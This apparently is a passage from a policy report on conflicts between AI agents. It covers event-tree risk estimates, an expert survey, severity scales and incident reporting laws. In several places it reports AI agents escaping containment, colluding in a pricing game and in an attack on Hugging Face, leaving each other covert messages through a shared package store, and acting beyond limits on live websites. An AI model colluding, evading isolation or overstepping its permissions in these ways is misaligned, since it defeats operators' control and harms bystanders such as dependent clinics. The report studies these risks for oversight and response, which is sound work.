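- They could release specialised software to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. This would deliberately start a new conflict between AI systems, and the hunter might escape control as well.

Dubber and Lazar similarly warn that completely removing a widely distributed agent could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Dependence on AI would make removal more disruptive. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues feared that people would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not simply turn them off.

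Acting early is cheaper, but responders have less evidence at that point. Suppose that disconnecting a region's network for a day costs $200 million and would certainly prevent an escape that would cost $50 billion. On average, disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 0.4%. Responders will rarely be able to tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%, so they may wait for better evidence until only the expensive options remain. They can make a false alarm cost much less than $200 million by preparing cheaper measures in advance, such as suspending one agent's credentials or isolating one part of a network.

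### Building an event tree

An event tree divides a route into steps to estimate its probability. Event trees are part of probabilistic risk assessment, a set of methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have adapted these methods to AI.

An analyst chooses a starting event and an outcome, then lists in order what has to go wrong in between. The analyst estimates the probability of each step, given that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole path. The figures in this table are invented.

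| Step | Without a shared cause | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A serious conflict occurs within a year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It spreads beyond its operators | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| It reaches an essential service | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It escapes containment for three days | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All four happen | 0.0006 | 0.0081 |

The first column corresponds to about one such event in 1,700 years, and the second to about one in 120 years, or 13.5 times as many. By comparison, if the analyst's estimate for one step is half the true value, the correct result is only twice the calculated one. A shared cause might be a flaw in a model that runs the fighting agents, the essential service's software and the defenders' tools.

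The columns differ because three estimates were raised, but an analyst who ignores dependence between steps can be wrong even when every separate estimate is correct. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, each of the last three steps has a probability of 0.1. In the tenth year, attackers know of a flaw that affects all three steps, and each step's probability is 0.6. An analyst who studied each step separately would correctly estimate its average probability as 0.15, then multiply the three averages to get about 0.0034. The true average probability that all three happen is 0.0225, almost seven times higher, and 96% of it comes from the years when attackers know of the flaw.

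Looking for shared causes is therefore usually a better use of time than refining any one figure. The analyst should ask whether the safeguards use the same model, cloud provider, login system or staff, and whether one event, such as a war or a heatwave, would strain them all. If the engineers who must contain the conflict can log in only through the network under attack, the last two steps will almost always happen together.

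This tree ends with a conflict that has reached an essential service and gone uncontained for three days. Such a conflict would usually cause far less than $100 billion in losses. It would become a catastrophe only after further steps, such as the failure of manual controls and a much longer outage. Other routes to catastrophe need their own trees, and no tree can include a route that nobody has thought of.

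### What 272 experts estimated

Since there are no past catastrophes of this kind, Saeri and colleagues asked experts, using the Delphi method. Participants answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The team recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

The experts were given a list of 24 risks and rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group behind the study, told them to use the highest applicable level if an event caused several kinds of harm. The experts rated each risk once for a future with no new precautions against AI risks,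 and once for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

One of the 24 risks was "multi-agent risks", in which 109 participants claimed expertise. Participants estimated the probability that these risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10%, even with the pragmatic precautions. It was presumably higher without them, because precautions lowered the expected severity of every risk. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe risks or the five that participants most often named as a top concern. Without new precautions, AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, at 21.5%. Across the 24 risks, typical expected harm was around the middle of the five levels, and experts disagreed most about how likely the extremes were.

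Even the lower end of that range is high. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. The invented event tree would give 1% a year only if each of its last three steps had a probability of about 0.32, slightly more than in the shared-cause column, and the outcome at the end of the tree is much less severe than a catastrophe. The experts may expect safeguards to fail together, but the category they rated also includes collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, so the probability of a catastrophic conflict should be lower than the figure for the whole category.

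There are other reasons to doubt the estimates. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for disasters that kill about 800 million people, so the different definition may explain much of the gap.

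The financial threshold also makes the results easy to misread, because an event that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. Yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the study's online announcement (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*), asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes instead of just AI. If not, the experts may have blamed AI for disasters that would happen anyway.

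The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 depends on how correlated the risks are. If 18 of the risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the combined chance would be 89%. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different headings, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. One participant described multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks, which suggests considerable overlap.

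The survey is good evidence that many people who study AI risks take multi-agent catastrophes seriously, but it is a weak basis for estimating their probability. It also predates the incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

### Does rivalry between AI systems protect people?

Some people think having many competing AI systems makes a catastrophe less likely. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, argued in a 2023 essay for *Wired* that AI systems could hold one another accountable, as rival companies and opposing lawyers do. He proposed giving AI systems verifiable identities, so that people and other systems can tell which one did what, and rewarding systems that expose misconduct.

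This view assumes that no system becomes too strong for the others to restrain, and that rivals gain more from exposing each other than from colluding. It also assumes that rivals can detect each other's misconduct, and that someone can act on their reports without a fight that harms bystanders. The evidence on collusion is discouraging, since agents colluded both in Anthropic's pricing game and in the attack on Hugging Face. But most of the agents in that attack ran on the same model, and systems from competing developers might have more reason to report each other.

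Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in a 2021 essay that competition between AI systems could ruin human interests even without open hostility. In one of his scenarios, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another. Companies that slow down to consult people lose business to faster competitors. Production keeps growing, and by the time it consumes resources that people need to survive, nobody can stop it.

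Critch's view assumes that neglecting human needs gives a company a lasting advantage, and that governments and customers fail to remove this advantage while they still can. The first assumption is plausible wherever the harm falls on outsiders, as it does when two agents crash a platform that a clinic depends on. The second is much less certain. Governments are often slow to act against pollution and unsafe products, but they do act, and the companies Critch describes would have to outpace them everywhere.

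Rivalry probably protects people in some settings and harms them in others. A bank's defensive agent that catches an intruder and alerts the staff works much as Brin hopes, because the bank would lose money if the intruder succeeded, and the staff can lock the intruder out. Two agents fighting over memory have no such reason to protect the clinic. Their operators could give them one by making the company whose agent caused a crash pay for the clinic's losses, but only if the logs showed which agent caused it.

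## Choosing among the severity scales already in use

No widely used severity scale was designed for conflict between AI agents. The closest candidates serve other purposes: sorting press reports about AI, forecasting its risks, explaining nuclear accidents to the public, and deciding which cyberattacks need a government response. On most of them, a conflict in which two agents crash a shared platform would rank near the bottom or get no rating. That may be right for one broken platform, but a useful scale would also distinguish that incident from a similar conflict that nearly shut down a hospital.

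### The MIT tracker

The main scale for AI incidents takes its categories from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's framework, which draws on the center's experience annotating about 100 incidents. The framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates harm that happened from harm that had a reasonable chance of happening, which counts as a near miss if the danger was imminent. The framework has no severity levels because Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to later versions.

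CSET attributes harm to an AI system only if the harm would not have happened without the system's behaviour. The platform conflict passes this test because neither agent would have kept restarting the platform on its own. The test can fail if two agents each do enough damage to destroy the same database, because the database would still have been lost if only one of them had acted. An investigator can avoid this problem by asking what would have happened if neither agent had acted.

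*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added severity levels for ten of CSET's kinds of harm, along with a tool that uses a language model to rate cases in the AI Incident Database. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates those harms without seeing the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to mistakes.

This work became the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker now has 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The three new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

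*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of the tracker's data that rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, which would suit a cascade. In the platform conflict, the two companies' losses would be direct harm and the clinic's missed appointments indirect. But the tracker covers only reported incidents, so it may leave out many fights between agents. It also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many small fights.

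The ratings are not very reliable, but neither are people's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and rated ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement on severity, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is only "fair" by a common convention. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

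The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final rating for each harm. Several language models matched these final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because ratings agreed on after discussion are probably less erratic than one person's first attempt. Some models were also inconsistent when they repeated the task. Across all the classifications in the pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 69%, even though it was among the best at matching the severity ratings. From earlier spot checks, Mylius estimated that the tool's severity rating differed by one or two levels from a human's in about 20% of incidents.

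The pilot's ten incidents are too few for firm conclusions, and it did not test whether a model rates incidents more leniently when its own developer's agent was involved. At least two people should therefore rate each conflict separately and record their reasons. A one-level difference between the ratings of two conflicts may reflect only who rated them.

### The Delphi study's uneven levels

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues used a version of the same scale to forecast harm. The thresholds that MIT FutureTech gave the experts cover ten kinds of harm, including these three:

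| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service |
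| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Continental to global collapse |

If the platform conflict cost the two companies $50,000, it would be rated level 2. The rating would be the same if a single faulty program had caused the outage.

Level 4 is so broad that it includes both a $100 million loss in which nobody is hurt and an event that kills 900,000 people. The ratio of dollars to deaths also changes from level to level. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death, while level 5 starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A level 4 financial loss and a level 4 death toll are therefore not equally bad.

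Mylius intended the levels only for comparisons within a category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be comparable across categories. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which is at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Yet the survey's rule that the highest level counts depends on the levels being comparable across categories.

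The scale also leaves a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, where NotPetya's damage of over $10 billion falls. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* gives a shorter version that extends level 4 to $100 billion, which would put NotPetya at level 4, and rounds doubtful cases down. Rounding down helps keep severity from being exaggerated in statistics, but it is risky when responders use the rating to decide whether to act.

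One advantage of using the highest level is that a dispute about one kind of harm may not change the overall rating. On deaths alone, the Iberian blackout would be at level 3 if we use the eight deaths that officials reported, and at level 4 if we use the later estimate of 167 extra deaths in Spain. Its overall rating would be level 4 in either case, because the grid collapsed across two countries.

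The disadvantage is that harms in different categories do not add up to a higher level. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria to ten incidents, with level 4 harm as one of the main triggers for an international response. Two of the incidents, a wave of sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm among chatbot users, scored 3 in several categories but did not meet the numerical thresholds for level 4 in any. Similarly, a conflict between agents that killed 99 people, cost $99 million and exposed a million people's private data would remain at level 3.

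Near misses also score low. In another of the ten cases, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million tokens that software uses to log in. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3, but judged that it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. The case met only a separate criterion for near misses.

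### Six levels for forecasting

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a more consistent scale. Assessors use it to judge what an AI system might do, before anything has happened. It has six levels, and the table gives the minimum deaths and damage for each.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Example events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash, a $20 million theft |
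| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant to be $400 billion) | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War, a pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war, an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period |

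Wisakanto and colleagues made the steps between levels widen towards the top because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one. They set the thresholds after the first by multiplying successive numbers from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, starting at 21. This gives 21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270 and so on, which they rounded. Level 2 starts at about 20 times as many deaths as level 1, but level 6 starts at more than 140 times as many as level 5.

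At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage threshold is $10 million per death. By that ratio, level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion looks like an error. Hurricane Katrina supports this reading, because it is listed as an example of level 3 but caused well over $40 billion in damage. The examples also need some care, because the one for level 5 is a pandemic worse than Covid-19, although Covid-19's official death toll of about seven million would already put it at that level.

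NotPetya would be at level 3 on this scale, and the Iberian blackout at level 2, whether judged by the estimated 167 deaths or by any of the main estimates of its cost. The platform conflict would fall below level 1, as would many serious conflicts between companies' agents, because the scale starts at one death or $10 million. The scale also covers effects between states, from small trade sanctions at level 1 to nuclear war between major powers at level 6, which would help in assessing agents that governments send against each other.

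Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that a team do the rating. Members estimate independently, compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This is the opposite of Thompson's rounding down, and it suits forecasts because an assessor who misses a serious route to harm may leave it without safeguards.

The assessors then combine each severity level with one of nine likelihood levels to get a risk level from 0 to 9. Events of very different severity can get the same risk level. An event on the scale of a plane crash gets a 5 if its chance is at least one in ten, and so does an event on the scale of the Second World War if its chance is between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. Anyone who uses the framework for conflicts should therefore report the severity level alongside the risk level.

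The framework also lists ways harm can spread, such as many copies of a system making the same decision. Assessors can use this list to extend a scenario, for example by asking what happens if every agent based on one model locks out its rivals on the same day. But the severity level does not record how far the harm spread or whether anyone could still stop the agents.

### What the nuclear scale adds

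The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is the best-known attempt to rate failed safeguards as well as harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that countries could tell the public promptly and consistently how serious an event was. National officers in more than 60 countries rate events from 0 (no safety significance) to 7 (a major accident). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, according to *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009). A single death from radiation is rated level 4, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident level 7.

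The officers judge each event in three areas:

- *People and the environment* covers radiation doses and releases of radioactive material.
- *Barriers and controls* covers high radiation or spilled material inside a major facility, even if nobody outside is affected, as the JAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale* explains.
- *Defence in depth* covers events that did no harm but in which safety measures did not work as intended.

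The highest of the three judgements becomes the rating, so a near miss can reach level 3. It cannot go higher, because levels 4 to 7 require actual consequences.

These three areas would work well for conflicts between AI agents. On 8 July 2026, three days before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared package store. This event would have rated near zero on a scale based only on harm, but a scale with a separate rating for barriers would have recorded that the isolation between the agents had failed.

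The manual also explains why radiation doses alone would be a poor measure of an accident's severity. A fast evacuation can keep doses low after a serious release. Likewise, a quick response can keep the losses from a conflict small even though the agents escaped every automatic safeguard. The next operator may not respond as quickly.

The nuclear scale covers only civil safety and excludes security events and deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation. A scale for AI conflict should not copy this exclusion, because a conflict between agents may start as an accident and turn into an attack, and responders may not know for weeks which it is. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because responders can rarely determine it at the start.

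### How the nuclear scale fared at Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant showed how hard it is to rate an event that is still unfolding. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011, the Japanese safety authority first rated the accident at level 4. By 18 March, it had given each damaged reactor its own rating, mostly level 5, according to Albright and Walrond in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. They pointed out that the radioactivity from the separate buildings was a collective hazard.

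On 12 April, a month after the earthquake, the government raised the rating to 7. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on how much radiation had escaped; conditions at the plant had not suddenly worsened. This put Fukushima at the same level as Chernobyl, although it had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material by then.

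Some specialists told The Christian Science Monitor that the scale's definitions were vague and left too much to each country's interpretation (*How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?*). Understanding Uncertainty, a project run by statisticians at the University of Cambridge, asked whether a scale with nothing above level 7 was fit for purpose.

In *Nuclear accidents*, the British nuclear safety expert David Smythe argues that Fukushima showed INES to be unfit for purpose, and he proposes replacing it with a scale of his own that has no fixed levels. It works like the magnitude scale for earthquakes, which measures the energy released rather than the damage in a particular town. Each increase of 1 means that ten times as much radioactivity escaped. In Smythe's *Appendix* (2011), Chernobyl has a magnitude of 8.0. A release a tenth as large would have a magnitude of 7.0,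 so the scale would separate Chernobyl from Fukushima, which INES puts at the same level.

Even this scale depends on a good estimate of the release. Estimates for the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union range from 74 to 1,850 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity). These give magnitudes from 6.2 to 7.6, so a single figure with a decimal point can look more precise than the evidence behind it.

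A similar scale for conflicts between AI agents would be hard to build, because such conflicts have nothing that corresponds to the amount of radioactivity released. Money is the most obvious substitute. If the magnitude were the number of zeros in the dollar loss, a $1 million conflict would rate 6 and NotPetya about 10, and the scale would have no upper limit. But deaths would not count, and a near miss would have no magnitude. Fixed levels that cover several kinds of harm are less elegant but probably more useful here.

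Fukushima's most useful lesson may be to rate an incident as a whole. Rating each reactor separately made the accident look smaller than it was, and rating each platform separately could do the same for a conflict between agents on three platforms at once. Raters should also date the first rating, call it provisional and say what evidence would change it, so that a later increase looks less like the correction of a cover-up.

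### National scales for cyber incidents

A conflict between AI agents on a network is also a cyber incident, and several governments already rate the severity of such incidents. Their scales are meant mainly for deciding who responds.

The White House published a US schema in 2016 with six levels, from 0 (baseline) to 5 (emergency). Federal agencies rate an incident by how it might affect public health and safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. An effect is possible at level 2, a demonstrable effect is likely at level 3, and a significant effect is likely at level 4. Level 5 is for an imminent threat to lives, government stability or wide-scale infrastructure services. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant and call for a coordinated federal response.

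The platform conflict would probably be at level 0 or 1, and a fight that threatened to black out several states would be at level 5. A dangerous conflict can therefore be rated highly under the schema before it has done much harm. But the schema mixes severity with likelihood and urgency, so a later reader cannot tell whether a level 4 incident did serious damage or only seemed likely to. It also describes what the attacker may have intended, which helps little when two operators only wanted faster applications.

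The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US networks, uses a more detailed scoring system. Its analysts assess eight factors:

- the effect on the victim's operations;
- the effect on its information;
- how difficult recovery will be;
- what the intruder has been seen doing;
- where in the network this happened;
- who the intruder seems to be;
- how much other sectors depend on the victim;
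- what the national impact would be if the victim lost all service.

A weighted average gives a score from 0 to 100, which places the incident in a priority level between baseline and emergency. The last two factors are especially useful for conflicts. A platform that handles hospital discharges and insulin orders would score higher than one that hosts games, even if both were down for the same hour. But averaging can hide one severe factor. The eight factors have different weights, but if they were weighted equally, an incident with seven factors at 20 and one at 100 would score only 30. The system also assumes that one party is the intruder and another is the victim, but when two agents fight, each may be both.

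The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced six categories of cyber incident in 2018. The worst, category 1, is a national cyber emergency, which causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The lower categories depend largely on the size of the organisation affected. A serious attack on a large organisation is category 3, one on a medium-sized organisation is category 4, and one on a small organisation is category 5. The category also helps determine whether ministers, the NCSC or the police lead the response.

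If the platform belonged to a medium-sized company, the conflict might fall in category 4, though the definitions refer to cyberattacks and do not clearly cover accidental conflicts. Company size can also be misleading, because a small software company may support hundreds of clinics. Responders would have to look beyond the company to see that an essential service was at risk.

In 2025, the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body with roots in the insurance industry, began rating systemic events, meaning those that affect many organisations at once. A committee of experts assigns each event a category from 1 to 5 (the worst), based on the financial loss in the UK and the number of organisations affected. The committee considers only events that could cost more than £100 million, so it would not rate the platform conflict.

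Two early decisions by the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre show how such a scale could deal with cascades. The centre treated the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event, because they happened close together, used similar methods and were claimed by the same group. It put them in category 2, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million. Later that year, it put an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in category 3. That attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers that had not been attacked themselves. A committee could count the victims of a conflict between AI agents in the same way. But the centre rates an event only once it has enough data, and its categories leave out deaths that have no financial cost and disasters that responders prevented.

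The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a software flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it would be to exploit and how much damage exploiting it could do to the affected system. It is not a scale for incidents, because a flaw scored 10 may never cause harm, and two agents can wreck a platform by using valid passwords, without exploiting any software flaw.

### Matching a scale to the job

For now, the best scale depends on the purpose of the rating. The MIT categories are the most practical for recording a past conflict, provided the record gives the level for each kind of harm and not just the highest. The six levels are better for comparing possible disasters, because they treat money and lives more consistently. During an emergency, operators should use their national cyber agency's scale, since the people who can help already work with it. None of these scales replaces a check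 of the legal reporting thresholds, which differ from all of them.

The largest gaps in these scales concern loss of control and shared responsibility. Apollo Research's three degrees of lost control are too broad to rank most incidents. The nuclear scale's separate judgement of failed barriers is a better model, although it would need new definitions for software. No scale adjusts its rating when several operators share responsibility, and the tracker only lists the developers and deployers allegedly involved. This second gap matters because a conflict is harder to stop when no single operator can end it.

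| Scale | Actual harm | Potential harm | Spread | Loss of control | Several responsible parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker | Yes, by kind of harm | No | Partly, as indirect harm | No | Listed, but not rated |
| Delphi version | Yes, but with uneven levels | Yes, as a forecast | Partly, as infrastructure damage | No | No |
| Six harm levels | Only from one death or $10 million | Yes, as a forecast | Considered in scenarios, but not rated | Considered in scenarios, but not rated | No |
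| Nuclear scale | Yes | Up to level 3 | Partly, as local or wider consequences | Partly, as failed barriers | No |
| US schema | Yes, mixed with potential harm | Yes, mixed with actual harm | Partly, as national effects | No | No |
| CISA scoring system | Yes | Yes | Yes, as other sectors' dependence | Partly, as difficulty of recovery | No |
| NCSC categories | Yes | Partly, as risk to larger organisations | Partly, as effects on essential services | No | No |
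| Cyber Monitoring Centre | Financial loss only | No | Yes, as the number of organisations | No | No |

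## Which incidents must be reported, and which the rules miss

Legislators set their own thresholds and time limits for reporting incidents, so a severity rating does not determine whether anyone has to report one. As of December 2026, most AI-specific reporting duties fall on the companies that develop the largest models, and most apply only after serious harm. If two agents crash a shared computing platform and a clinic loses a morning's appointments, the companies running the agents probably do not have to report it under these rules.

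### Duties in force and duties on the way

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Seems to apply, but many high-risk rules start only in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force |
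| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal practices | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | None fixed by law | Voluntary |

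The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Because the disruption must be irreversible, a long power cut might not count if engineers can end it, as with the OECD's similar wording. The definition includes indirect harm, so it could cover cascades. For example, a death in a hospital that ran out of beds could count even if the agents only crashed a booking system.

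Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table run from the day the provider or the system's user becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. While investigating, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

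It is unclear whether this duty applies yet. In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the article's start date as 2 August 2026. Read literally, the reporting duty already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a regulator might struggle to enforce the duty until those rules take effect.

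Article 73 may not require providers to report some of the worst conflicts to an AI regulator. In sectors with existing, equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure, providers would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's own rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. If a conflict between AI agents blacked out a region, the provider might report the outage to a cybersecurity authority, which could record it without asking whether AI agents had caused it.

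According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide from July 2025, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the model is running inside a customer's agent, the developer may learn this long after the customer noticed a problem.

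California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to actual harm such as death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
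- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

One injury can therefore be enough to require a report if a developer loses control of its model, but a purely financial loss has to exceed $1 billion. A conflict that cost $900 million and hurt nobody would normally not have to be reported. Nor would three conflicts with the same cause that cost $400 million each, if officials treated them as separate incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It concludes that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

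New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The shorter limit may not always produce a faster report. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor described the 72 hours as starting when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If a company took three weeks to determine that a critical safety incident had occurred, its New York report would be due on day 24. Its California report would have been due on day 15 if officials there counted from the first sign of trouble.

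According to IRMI, a publisher on risk management, a New York report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The list does not include other AI systems involved, so a developer could complete a report on a conflict between two systems without mentioning the other one. Members of the public, such as a clinic affected by an incident, can also file reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

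### Federal steps in the US and a channel to China

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent that has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. The federal government has so far relied on demands and voluntary guidance. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a live website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force called for immediate disclosure of such incidents. In mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report them, Hoefer writes. The process will need a threshold for which incidents to report, because the original demand didn't include one.

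The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The practices range from limiting agents' access to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

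This definition covers much more than the state laws, but it fits conflict imperfectly. For example, the two agents that crash the shared platform may not break any rule their operators set. An agent that disabled a rival's account on its own initiative would be more likely to qualify. It would not qualify if a hacker or another hostile party had tricked it into doing so, because the agencies treat actions directed by an adversary as instructed.

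Under the practices, each organisation should set its own severity scoring. The agencies have left further work on severity scores for later and have not settled who should coordinate a response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks.

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If one state's defensive agent disabled the other's servers, such a channel could help leaders find out whether anyone had ordered it. But it would have to work within minutes, and officials on both sides would have to know what their own agents had done.

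### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

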